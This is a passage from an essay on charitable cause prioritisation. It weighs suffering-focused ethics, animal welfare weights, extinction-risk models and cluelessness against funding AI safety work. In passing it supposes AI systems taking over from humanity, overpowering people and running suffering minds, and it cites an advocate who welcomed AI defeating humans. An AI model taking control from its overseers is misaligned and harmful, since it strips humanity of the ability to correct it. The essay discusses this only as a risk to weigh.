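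Coefficient Giving has changed how fast it spends on health more than what it funds. Its *Request for Proposals* from the same year acknowledges that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth does not focus on transformative AI. It offers $10–30 million for projects that do, which is at most 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving is giving to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. These projects include research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change. Possible changes include giving health a different weight relative to income, and moving money away from problems that AI might soon solve.

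## Views that put suffering first, and the place of animals

The comparisons so far measure an AI catastrophe by the lives or years of life lost. Some donors measure it by suffering instead. They may see the end of humanity as a much smaller loss than others do, or as no loss at all, so they can expect a catastrophe without putting its prevention first. Many of them also count farm animals, and doing so changes the comparison even for donors with more ordinary moral views.

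### What suffering-focused ethics claims

*Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness. One intuition behind it is that creating happy beings is less pressing than helping those who already exist, according to *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI.

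People who hold these views disagree about how strong the priority is. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni describes some views on which more suffering is acceptable only in exchange for a much larger amount of good, and stricter ones on which no amount of good can outweigh the worst suffering. He also describes the Asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding gives priority to those who are or will be in extreme suffering.

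How much humanity's survival is worth depends on which of these a donor accepts. If H is the happiness the future would contain, S the suffering, and k the extra weight on suffering, then the value that extinction destroys is

V = H − k × S

Suppose 99 out of every hundred people would flourish and one would suffer just as intensely. With equal weights, V is 98 per hundred people. With k at 100, V is −1, and survival is slightly worse than extinction. On the strictest views, no amount of H could outweigh that one person's agony. On the Asymmetry, the happiness of people not yet born doesn't count towards H, so there is little to outweigh the suffering in a long future.

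### Why survival could increase suffering

Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets. Scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel pain, and most would die soon after birth, as most wild animals do. Useful programs inside large AI systems might also suffer, and the systems' owners might run them anyway.

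Colonisation could also relieve suffering, for example if humans found and helped wild animals elsewhere. Tomasik expected little from this, since nobody has found any such animals, they might not be sentient, and humanity might not pay for the missions. He also argued that life on a planet uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds, and even a low rate of suffering among them would add up to a huge total. The 70 percent is still a personal judgment about technologies that don't exist, and much of it depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

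Unlike a pandemic that kills everyone, an AI able to replace humanity would probably colonise space, and it might run experiments on sentient creatures or build minds that suffer. Tomasik presumed that such an AI would be less humane than one with human values, though he allowed that some AIs that replaced humanity would cause less suffering. Suppose human-led expansion would cause 0.5 units of suffering. Preventing an AI takeover would halve the total if AI-led expansion would cause 1 unit, but increase it if AI-led expansion would cause only 0.3. Someone who cares only about suffering can therefore have a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it depends on a guess about what the AI would do afterwards.

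Safety work could also make some failures worse. If developers tried to build an AI that creates as many happy minds as possible but got the definition of happiness slightly wrong, it might create an enormous number of miserable ones. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have less reason to create miserable minds. Partly for this reason, DiGiovanni thinks aligning AI with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent the worst outcomes.

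### Suffering now or suffering later

Donors with these views can try to relieve extreme suffering today or to reduce *s-risks*, which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, points its supporters to organisations of both kinds: the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on advanced AI, and Animal Ethics, which advocates for animals.

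The argument for prioritising s-risks starts from how bad the worst futures could be. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the world goes on much as it is, with one unit of suffering, and a 10 percent chance of a future with a trillion units. Turning the first future into a paradise would reduce expected suffering by 0.1 units, whereas lowering the chance of the second by one percentage point would reduce it by ten billion units.

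Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, compared two kinds of charity in this way. One helps billions of animals in the near term. The other does nothing for them but is 1 percent better at improving the far future, which he supposed might contain the equivalent of 10³⁸ people for 10¹⁰ years. Let m be the small fraction of that future's suffering that a charity can affect after every discount for failure, bad luck and ignorance. The future-focused charity reduces more suffering if

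0.01 × m × 10⁴⁸ > 10⁹

or, in other words, if m is larger than about 10⁻³⁷. Hardly any doubt about the future is strong enough to justify a smaller number than that.

Tomasik did not find this decisive. Charities for animals also affect the far future, perhaps by making concern for other creatures more normal, so the 1 percent advantage needs its own argument. The chance of accidentally making the far future worse is "often uncomfortably close to 50%". He also distrusted calculations that a tiny probability of an enormous benefit can dominate, because further considerations tend to reverse them. He concluded that work on the far future probably has the higher expected value, but he wanted at least 40 percent of his own resources to go to short-term efforts such as humane slaughter. He made this concession even though he had helped found the institute that became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

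A donor who believes that AI will soon take control has a further reason to consider s-risks. The far future is hard to improve largely because the effects of small changes fade or turn harmful over the centuries. DiGiovanni replies that AI might lock the world into a lasting state within decades, so a donor would only have to foresee what pushes the world towards one state or another. Avoiding the worst states may also be easier than fully aligning AI. Someone who thinks that humanity will lose control whatever anyone does could still find it worth funding research that makes AI systems less prone to destructive conflict, though most donors who have given up on alignment don't have this second aim.

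The best defence of short-term work rests on the limits of what people can know. In *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* and a companion essay, Vinding considers someone who accepts that nobody can tell whether an act raises or lowers suffering in the long run. Suppose this person has 95 percent confidence in a morality that counts all consequences and 5 percent in one that counts only those people can realistically assess. They cannot use the first to choose between acts, so they should act on the second, however little confidence they have in it. Jesse Clifton, another writer on suffering whom Vinding cites, thinks that such an approach probably means attending to near-term consequences.

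The argument works only if the long-run view gives no guidance at all. A person who thinks that research on AI conflict is 51 percent likely to help does have some guidance under the moral view in which they have 95 percent confidence, and the scale of the future makes it hard to ignore. Vinding himself doubts that people are completely clueless. His illustrations also place almost all the value a person can influence within the next 700 years in one case and the next 10,000 in another, and both periods are easily long enough for work on AI to matter.

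Accepting only the Asymmetry isn't enough to justify prioritising near-term causes either. *The asymmetry and the far future*, whose author finds the view very implausible, argues that it still puts its supporters under pressure to treat the long-run future as overwhelmingly important. Although the view gives no weight to the happiness that people miss by never existing, it still counts the misery of those who would exist. Someone who holds the Asymmetry and gives to near-term causes therefore needs to doubt that anyone can reduce that misery.

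### How much a chicken counts

A donor can prefer animal work to AI work without any special concern for suffering, simply because so many animals are farmed. Farmers worldwide kill at least 70 billion land animals a year for meat, according to DiGiovanni, up from about 10 billion in 1970. Most are chickens, which live for about six weeks, so roughly eight billion are alive at any time, about one for every person.

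The 2022 comparison's figure of $450 for animal work rested on an assumed multiple of global health. A more explicit estimate needs three inputs: n, the number of hen-years that a dollar improves; g, the size of the improvement as a share of a good year for a hen; and w, the value of a hen's good year relative to a human's. The cost of a human-equivalent year is then

1 / (n × g × w)

Suppose for illustration that a dollar spent on campaigns against cages improves ten hen-years by a tenth each. The equivalent of a year of human life then costs 1 / w dollars, where w is the value of a hen-year relative to a human year. By comparison, bed nets cost about $92 per year of life, if $5,500 saves a child who lives another 60 years, and the 2022 estimate for AI work was about $35.

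| Weight of a hen's year (human = 1) | Where the weight comes from | Cost per human-equivalent year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/390 | number of neurons | $390 |
| 1/92 | break-even with nets | $92 |
| 1/35 | break-even with AI work | $35 |
| 1/3 | mainly behaviour | $3 |

The lowest weight is the ratio of a chicken's neurons (about 220 million) to a human's (about 86 billion). At that weight, nets do about four times as much good as hen campaigns. The highest weight is close to the central estimate that Rethink Priorities published in 2023, after it scored species on traits that may indicate how intensely they can feel, such as what an animal will give up to avoid pain. At that weight, hen campaigns do about thirty times as much good as nets and about twelve times as much as AI work. Rethink Priorities was very unsure of its estimate, and its range for chickens, from about 0.002 to 0.87, includes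 every weight in the table.

Neither method measures the strength of a feeling directly. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans, but few people conclude that an elephant's pain matters three times as much. Behaviour can suggest that a hen feels pain, but she could avoid the same floor whether the pain was faint or agonising.

The result of averaging the two methods depends on the unit. If a human year counts as one, and a donor thinks a hen's year is equally likely to be worth 1/390 or 1/3 of that, the average is about 1/6 and hen campaigns cost $6 for the equivalent of a human year. If a hen's year counts as one, a human year is worth either 390 or 3 hen-years, about 196 on average, and the campaigns cost $196. The donor's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the campaigns are much cheaper than nets in the first and more expensive in the second. Philosophers call this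 the two envelopes problem and have not agreed on a solution. A donor who says that animals win "in expectation" has usually made the human year the unit without saying so.

A high p(doom) makes AI work more competitive. At a p(doom) of 50 percent, with the catastrophe in year 8 and the 2022 assumption that $3 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, AI work costs about $2.30 per year of life. A hen reform whose benefits run for ten years would lose a fifth of its value, which raises its cost from $3 to just under $4 at the highest weight. AI work is then less than twice as cost-effective, so a donor who doubts the 2022 estimate even slightly could prefer hens. At the neuron weight, AI work is about 200 times as cost-effective, and a donor would have to think it nearly useless to prefer hens.

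Putting suffering first further strengthens the case for helping hens over funding bed nets or AI work, because much of the value of those two comes from good years of life. Counting only beings alive today weakens that case, and hardly makes sense for chickens. A reform that takes effect next year helps almost no broiler chicken now alive, and may even change which chickens hatch. A donor who insists that an act must benefit particular existing beings would have to ignore nearly all farm-animal work. Most people drawn to that idea avoid this result by adding the Asymmetry, which lets them object to creating miserable animals without feeling obliged to create happy people.

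### Extinction would end factory farming

If chickens matter morally, human extinction would have a benefit, because it would close every farm. Whether that benefit could outweigh the loss of humanity again depends on how much weight a chicken gets relative to a human. There is about one farmed chicken alive for each person, so if a chicken gets a third of a human's weight, its year would have to be more than three times as bad, on the scale of its own feelings, as a human's year is good. If the weight is based on neuron counts, it would have to be 390 times as bad. Including laying hens, farmed fish and wild animals would change the result, and a donor who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness could easily conclude that the present world is worse than an empty one.

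One animal advocate welcomed the idea that AI might defeat humanity, arguing that humans cause most of the world's unnecessary suffering. A commenter asked why the same reasoning would not justify an engineered virus. The advocate called the comparison unfair and would not discuss it, although it is the obvious question. People who hold suffering-focused views have given better answers.

Tomasik recommends that opponents of space colonisation cooperate with the majority who want humanity to survive. They have almost no chance of stopping colonisation, and they can get more by offering their support in exchange for safeguards against suffering than by fighting a majority that would come to despise them. He compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats first. This is a convincing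 reason not to sabotage other people's work on survival. It is a much weaker reason to fund that work, because a donor who gives to hen campaigns is already cooperating by not interfering.

Another answer appeals to moral uncertainty. A person who is 60 percent confident in a suffering-focused view still has a 40 percent chance of being wrong about the value of everyone's future, and extinction would leave nobody to discover the mistake. DiGiovanni sets out this argument and the reply that futures full of suffering also tend to be ones where humans have lost control and can no longer correct anything. Almost every moral view opposes extreme suffering, but views differ on the value of adding happy people. He therefore thinks uncertainty is a reason to improve the quality of future lives, as well as a possible reason to ensure that there are any.

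Some also argue that whoever replaced humanity might be worse, which is a weak argument for most kinds of extinction. Tomasik supposed that if humans did not colonise a region of space, aliens might, and that they would cause one unit of suffering. Human settlers would cause half a unit if humane values stayed in control and one unit if they did not. He gave these outcomes even odds, so human colonisation would cause 0.75 units on average. It would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving were above 75 percent, a figure he found hard to defend.

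In an AI catastrophe, the AI itself would remain as humanity's successor. The catastrophe might end animal farming but replace it with a larger source of suffering, or it might leave people alive but powerless, with the farms still running. This is the strongest answer to the worry about AI in particular, because it applies even if a person cares only about suffering. It also explains why Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, treats AI separately from asteroids and pandemics. He fears that preventing those would increase suffering, but thinks it reasonably likely that work against AI risk reduces it.

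### Whether animal advocates should work on AI

Some animal advocates have concluded that their movement should make AI its main concern. In 2025, *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* proposed replacing the goal of ending factory farming by 2100 with the goal of bringing advanced AI, and the people who control it, into line with animals' interests by 2030. It based this on even odds of AGI within five to ten years, and recommended reserving some effort in case AGI comes much later.

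According to the 2025 essay, whether AI ends or expands factory farming depends on whose interests the AI serves. An AI that works for meat producers might replace cows with fish, which are more efficient to farm and far more numerous, and could do so across millions of farms before anyone objected. Waiting until AGI exists would be risky because advocates might by then be unable to reach the people who control it. Practical work now includes persuading staff at AI companies, adding text sympathetic to animals to models' training data, and representing animals when governments write AI rules.

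The dispute continued in 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate week on whether AGI that goes well for humans would have a more than 70 percent chance of going well for animals. One campaigner answered that 70 percent was far too low. If AGI also has a 70 percent chance of going well for humans, the chance that it goes well for both is only 49 percent. The campaigner wanted most of the movement's resources to go to projects with a good chance of making AI better for animals. Under present trends, factory farming will keep growing for the rest of the century, so rapid technological change offers the first realistic hope of ending it.

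Advocates who accept this still disagree about whether animals need dedicated efforts. Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing organisation METR, had told the same campaigner that if animal groups lobby AI companies to train in their values, every other interest group may do the same, and most are more powerful. Models might also retain general principles such as fairness and compassion better than specific opinions. The campaigner later returned to favouring training on animal welfare, because models often drop ethical considerations while working on a realistic task.

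There is little evidence that advocates can change how models treat animals. In early 2026 Anthropic listed animal welfare among the considerations in the document that guides its Claude models, and Claude's scores on a test of harm to animals improved from one generation to the next. The campaigner at first attributed much of the improvement to that line, but after more research withdrew the claim and attributed the scores to Anthropic's general approach to values. If the withdrawal is right, the best result so far owed little to work specifically on animals.

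Present campaigns have a much better record. Even the campaigner who wants to redirect the movement thinks gradual welfare reforms are the only area where it has achieved real change. Present campaigns also do not depend on a forecast. The 2025 essay cited a prediction of AGI in 2030 from the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system. If the researchers are right, a movement that dropped its campaigns in 2026 would have allowed two decades of preventable suffering.

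The people who most expect AI to destroy humanity have less reason than others to switch from cage-free reforms to work on how AI treats animals. That work helps mainly in futures where someone manages to give AI the values they intend. Someone who puts catastrophe at 5 percent and utopia at 5 percent leaves a 90 percent chance of futures in between, where humans may do well while animals do badly and where ordinary AI safety work does little for animals. At a p(doom) of 80 percent, the chance of such futures is at most 20 percent. At the same p(doom), a cage-free reform that starts in two years and lasts ten would keep 68 percent of its expected value, assuming any catastrophe comes in year 8.

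That comparison leaves out scale. If farms after AGI would hold ten times as much suffering as today's for a hundred years, the amount at stake is a hundred times that of a reform covering every farm for ten years, and even a 20 percent chance of preventing it far outweighs the reform. Whether a donor should redirect money then depends on how much a dollar changes what AI does with animals, and nobody has measured that. Some projects are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Campaigns that attract news coverage can win reforms now, and the coverage adds people's objections to factory farming to the text that future models learn from. Research on meat substitutes would help animals if AI progress is slow, and would give a capable AI something to expand.

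## Counting future people and still choosing near-term causes

A donor who values future people and their happiness as much as present people and theirs seems to have the least reason to choose malaria nets over work on AI risk. A population of ten billion lasting a billion years would live 10¹⁹ years in total. If that future is at stake, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save an expected ten million years of life, about as many as a billion dollars' worth of nets.

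Even so, such a donor can fear AI but fund near-term work. They may think that humanity won't last long even if it survives AI, object to staking everything on a small chance, or doubt that anyone can tell which acts make the distant future better.

### The same danger in every century

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction usually makes it less valuable to reduce that risk. He starts from a model by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives is worth v and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving a given number of centuries is 1 − r multiplied by itself that many times, so the expected value of the future is

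v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent per century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures v, and humanity then faces the same prospects as before, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, which comes to v/r. The gain from the programme is

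f × r × v / r = f × v

The risk r cancels out because a higher r gives the programme more danger to remove but shortens the future in the same proportion. Removing one percent of the risk is worth 0.01v whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent, and removing all of it is worth no more than v. If a programme instead removes one percentage point, a higher r lowers its value. The gain is 0.05v when the risk is 20 percent and 0.5v when it is 2 percent.

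The success curve further lowers the value of the work for pessimists. If the work cuts the odds of catastrophe by the same small fraction k at any level of risk r, its value in this model is about k × (1 − r) × v. It is then worth about one-fiftieth as much at a risk of 99 percent as at 50 percent.

Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty. A trillionth of the years that eight billion people would live over a century is about ten months of one person's life, which bed nets can provide for about $73.

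The model alone does not make nets the better choice, however. A century of eight billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so 0.01v is eight billion years. If AI accounts for all of the risk and $3 billion removes a hundredth of it, as 80,000 Hours once estimated, AI work costs less than 40 cents per year of life, against about $92 for nets. A billion dollars spent on AI work would match the same sum spent on nets if it removed just one part in 73,000 of this century's risk. A donor who relies on the model to justify nets must therefore also doubt that AI work is anywhere near as tractable as 80,000 Hours thought. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk might be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the claim that the far future makes such work astronomically more valuable than anything else.

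Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people may live in them and live better. Thorstad tries several rates of growth and finds that growth helps least when the risk is high. At a risk of 20 percent, removing one percent of this century's risk gains 0.05v if the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. If the value grows with the square of that number, the gain is 0.45v. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the gain is about 6v. Thorstad doubts the last case, because demographers expect the population to shrink and expansion would have to begin soon to matter much in so dangerous a world. Still, his result depends heavily on the future staying about the same size. The interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* also depends on whether one uses ordinary population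 projections or calculations of how many people the universe could hold.

### If the danger passes

Most people who fear AI do not expect the same danger in every century. They fear the arrival of superintelligence, and they think that humanity will be much safer if it gets through that. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, philosophers call such a dangerous but temporary period a time of perils. If the risk drops from r to r′ after this century, surviving the century is worth v/r′, and the gain becomes

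f × r × v / r′

With r at 20 percent, r′ at 0.1 percent and f at 1 percent, the gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000v, or 2v. That is 200 times the 0.01v gain from the same programme if the danger never ends. If the danger is temporary, a higher estimate of present risk strengthens the case for AI work, because doubling r doubles the gain.

This works only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. The table uses Thorstad's formula for longer periods of danger to show the value of removing one percent of this century's risk when the risk starts at 20 percent.

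| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.28v | 0.01v |
| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 2.7v | 0.01v |

Thorstad compares humanity to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and they can expect a long life afterwards, they should go to great lengths to survive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and should try to enjoy the days they have.

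Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass unconvincing. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for example by acting as a single community. He replies that China and India each already contain over 15 percent of the world's people, so a united world would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does, and the risk would have to fall by much more than sevenfold. Another is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies care less about further consumption and spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists mainly fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety.

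Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand per century, out of a total risk of one in six. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably overpower a few colonists on Mars too. A reply to Thorstad, *Space settlement and the time of perils*, defends settlement as a way out of the dangerous period. Even if that is right about the long run, settlement would have to make people safe from AI quickly to matter to a donor who expects superintelligence within decades.

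None of these objections addresses the possibility that AI itself ends the danger. A superintelligence that shared human goals might prevent wars and engineered pandemics, and stop anyone from building a hostile rival. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but sets it aside as too large for the paper. In an earlier forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he likewise criticised only arguments "which do not appeal to AI". His case therefore omits the reason that people who fear AI are most likely to give for expecting the danger to end.

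Someone who sees AI as a one-time risk must accept part of the reply, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose AI brings a 15 percent risk this century and none later, while pandemics, wars and other technologies bring a 5 percent risk in every century. Removing one percent of the AI risk is then worth only about 0.03v, because humanity would last an average of 20 centuries under the other risks alone. If successful AI also reduced those risks to 0.1 percent per century, the same work would be worth 1.4v. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lists neglecting this background risk as one of the errors that inflate estimates of the value of preventing extinction. The donor therefore needs a view on how AI would affect the other risks, as well as on the risk from AI itself.

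But the donor does not need to be confident in that view. In the example with r at 20 percent, suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the risk falls to 0.1 percent after this century, and a 90 percent chance that it never falls. The expected gain is 0.21v, about 20 times what it would be if the danger were certain to continue. To bring it down to 0.02v, they would have to put the chance of lasting safety at half a percent. Being that sure the danger will continue seems hard to justify, especially with a technology they think powerful enough to end humanity. Thorstad's argument is a good objection to claims that ignore how risk changes over time, but it gives most people who fear AI little reason to prefer near-term causes, unless they object to letting an unlikely, very long future decide the matter.

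### Aversion to bad outcomes

All of this assumes that a donor should go by expected value, which treats a 1 percent chance of saving 100 people as equal to saving one for certain. Many people are averse to risk and would rather save the one. Whether risk aversion favours nets or AI work depends on what the donor is averse to.

A donor may be averse to the world turning out badly. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, models this with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes and less to the better ones. If a gamble has only two outcomes, its value is

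worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and R(p) can be p raised to a power k. Setting k to 1 gives ordinary expected value, and a larger k means more aversion to risk. With k at 1.5, which Pettigrew considers moderate, a birdwatcher would be as happy seeing 35 new species for certain as having an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

If survival is worth 100 and extinction nothing, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 in expected value. With k at 1.5, the same reduction is worth about 1.4 if p(doom) is 10 percent, 1.1 if it is 50 percent, 0.5 if it is 90 percent and 0.2 if it is 99 percent. This kind of caution strengthens the case for AI work when survival is fairly likely, because the donor is then insuring against a disaster, but weakens it when catastrophe is almost certain, because the donor is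 then betting on an unlikely outcome. Help that arrives this year keeps its full value in both cases, because people receive it whether or not a catastrophe follows.

Pettigrew reaches a stranger result by including a future worse than extinction. In his model, humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out in the next century, a one in 100,000 chance of a long happy future worth 10¹⁹ years of very happy life, and a one in ten million chance of an equally long miserable future, which is as bad as the happy one is good. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future worth 10¹¹ years of very happy life.

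A donation that lowers the chance of extinction makes all three futures in which humanity survives more likely, in proportion. If it lowers that chance by one in 100,000, the expected gain is about a billion years of very happy life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 ordinary years of life.

With k at 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from one in ten million to about one in seven million. The miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one, so a donation that makes both more likely does harm on balance. By the same reasoning, a charity that worked towards a painless end to humanity would do good. Pettigrew expects many readers to reject the underlying moral theory because of this, but he remains agnostic himself.

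The result depends on the odds. Pettigrew assumes that the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. If he had lowered the chance of misery enough to make the happy future 250 times as likely, the same attitude to risk would have favoured preventing extinction.

Pettigrew also argues that people who do not mind risk should sometimes act as if they did. He imagines the leader of eight climbers who are roped together, so that a fall would badly injure them all. Five want to carry on towards a summit and three would rather turn back, and he thinks the leader should turn back. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* connects this with Buchak's claim that people should be highly cautious by default in moral choices, especially when the main effects fall on future people. *Longtermism, risk, and extinction* accepts Pettigrew's conclusion for people who are averse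 to risk, but not its extension to everyone else. An obvious difficulty with the extension is that most of the future people whose caution it respects would never exist if donors acted on it.

Pettigrew does not include bed nets among his options, but using them to save a hundred children would be a certain gain, whereas preventing extinction is a loss in the cautious version of his model. A donor who accepts this version but would never help to end humanity is therefore left with bed nets or work that makes miserable futures less likely. Some AI work does the latter, and the same caution would strongly favour it.

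### Wanting to make a difference oneself

People who say they are too risk-averse to fund AI work often mean that they don't want to waste their money. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show that this attitude is separate from risk aversion. They imagine Evie, who has $1,000 to give. She believes that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but that her money has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of making the difference. She would rather support global health, where the money will probably help someone.

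Evie's choice makes sense if she is averse to risk in how much good her own contribution does. Fear of the world turning out badly would not justify it, because her gift to global health does not change the chance of extinction.

Greaves and colleagues argue that such a preference cannot come from pure benevolence, because it can favour a worse prospect for the world. Suppose that, without a donor's gift, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One gift adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. The second gift is better for the world, because both gifts give an even chance of 10, but the other possible outcome is 21 with the second and 20 with the first. Yet a donor averse to making no difference would choose the first.

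Such donors can also do worse as a group than they needed to. In another example, two people can each either save two lives for certain while causing some small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both people gamble, they save four lives for certain and cause no harm. But each dislikes the risk of achieving nothing, so both take the safe option, and together they save the same four lives but cause the small harm twice.

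This second objection applies less well to AI. The gambles in the example cancel out because one succeeds when the other fails, but everyone who funds AI safety is betting on the same event. If $3 billion would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, as the 2022 comparison assumed, three million donors giving $1,000 each would together have a 99.9 percent chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Donors who strongly wanted to avoid achieving nothing would therefore still fund bed nets, even if they decided as a group.

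The first objection does apply to AI, and Evie can respond in two ways. She can admit that she wants her own giving to achieve something. This wish is understandable, and Greaves and colleagues do not claim that it is always wrong, but it differs from wanting the world to go as well as possible. Alternatively, she can treat visible results as a practical safeguard against bad estimates, in which case her real reason is doubt about the numbers. Repairing the theory may not help her either, since *Better difference-making views* describes versions designed to avoid these problems and notes that most of them could support risky longtermist bets even more strongly than expected value does.

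### Refusing to follow tiny probabilities

Another donor might ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. People who put p(doom) at 10 or 50 percent cannot dismiss AI in this way, because they don't consider the catastrophe itself improbable. Greaves and colleagues point out that in Evie's case, the tiny probability is the chance that her gift makes the difference.

Setting a threshold for that chance gives odd results. On the 2022 figures, $1,000 has about one chance in three billion of preventing extinction, and $30 million has one in 100,000. A threshold between the two would lead a donor with $1,000 to ignore AI but not a foundation with $30 million, even if both were considering the same project. Thirty thousand donors with $1,000 each would all pass over work that they would fund if they pooled their money and decided together. Ignoring chances below the threshold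 therefore favours near-term causes only for a donor who considers their own gift in isolation.

The donor could instead ignore very unlikely futures, such as a billion years of happiness. In Pettigrew's model, leaving out both the long happy future and the long miserable one cuts the gain from preventing extinction from a billion years of very happy life to a million. That is still far more than the 7,000 years gained by saving a hundred children. His figures are illustrative, but they show that a donor can ignore these futures and still find that preventing extinction does more good. To choose nets, the donor would also have to expect a dollar to reduce the risk of extinction by much less than Pettigrew supposed.

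### Effects that nobody can judge

The arguments about risk depend on a donor knowing whether an act will make the future better or worse, even if only slightly. The philosopher Hilary Greaves questioned that assumption in 2016. The problem she described, known as cluelessness, is that there may be no sensible way to estimate an act's distant effects, which are likely to matter more than its immediate ones.

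Unpredictable effects don't complicate a choice when there is no evidence that one option makes them more likely than the other. Saving a child might lead to the birth of a future tyrant, but so might failing to save the child, so the two possibilities cancel. The choice becomes difficult when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no way of weighing them. For example, saving children from malaria could increase the population, which might speed up economic and technical progress but might also exhaust resources or destabilise a country.

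In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) argues that many of effective altruism's rankings of causes conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to act when long-run effects are so uncertain. He compares a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, with one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. If neither gift is better on every reasonable estimate of its long-run effects, a plausible rule permits either, though few people can accept that funding bed nets is no better than granting wishes.

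Cluelessness alone therefore does not favour near-term causes. If nobody can say whether preventing extinction or distributing nets is better for the world as a whole, the donor has no more reason to fund one than the other. In the debate about suffering, Vinding argued that people should then act on the consequences they can realistically assess. In 2025, four philosophers and researchers developed a precise theory from a similar idea.

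### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a donor should set aside, or "bracket", the people for whom nobody can tell which option is better, and decide based on the rest. It represents the donor's beliefs with a range of probabilities because the donor doesn't know enough to justify a single number. One option counts as better for a group only if its expected value for that group is higher on every probability in the range.

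They illustrate the theory with Mogensen's two charities. The gift to the malaria charity benefits one child by 10 units, and the gift to Make-A-Wish benefits another by 1. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs short of resources and gain 50 if it does not. The chance of a shortage is 30 percent if the money goes to wishes, and anywhere from 30 to 80 percent if it goes to nets. The totals are

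wishes: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6

nets, at the lowest chance of a shortage: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15

nets, at the highest: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

Nets are better at one end of the range and much worse at the other, so the donor is clueless about whether they are better overall. The donor is also clueless about what is better for future generations. If the donor sets future generations aside, only the two children are left to compare, and nets are better by 10 to 1.

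Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, because people usually know much less about distant effects than about immediate ones. They consider the reply that some events, such as human extinction, would determine the whole future and so make it predictable. They answer that someone can know the value of such an event without knowing whether a particular act makes it more likely. Reducing nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon, and warnings about catastrophe could give ideas to people who want to cause one. There may also be important possibilities that nobody has thought of, and there is no principled way to decide how probable they are.

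Greaves and MacAskill had already argued that no plausible amount of imprecision defeats the case for the far future. They doubted that any reasonable range of beliefs would include one on which $100 of work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives. Kollin and colleagues call this unjustified confidence. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, a minimum of 0.001 lives per $100 is not enough by itself to put AI work ahead of bed nets, which save about 0.018.

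### Nets against AI work

Bracketing removes the far future from the comparison, but people alive today also gain if AI work prevents a catastrophe. So whether bracketing favours nets over AI work depends on how sure a donor is that AI work lowers the risk.

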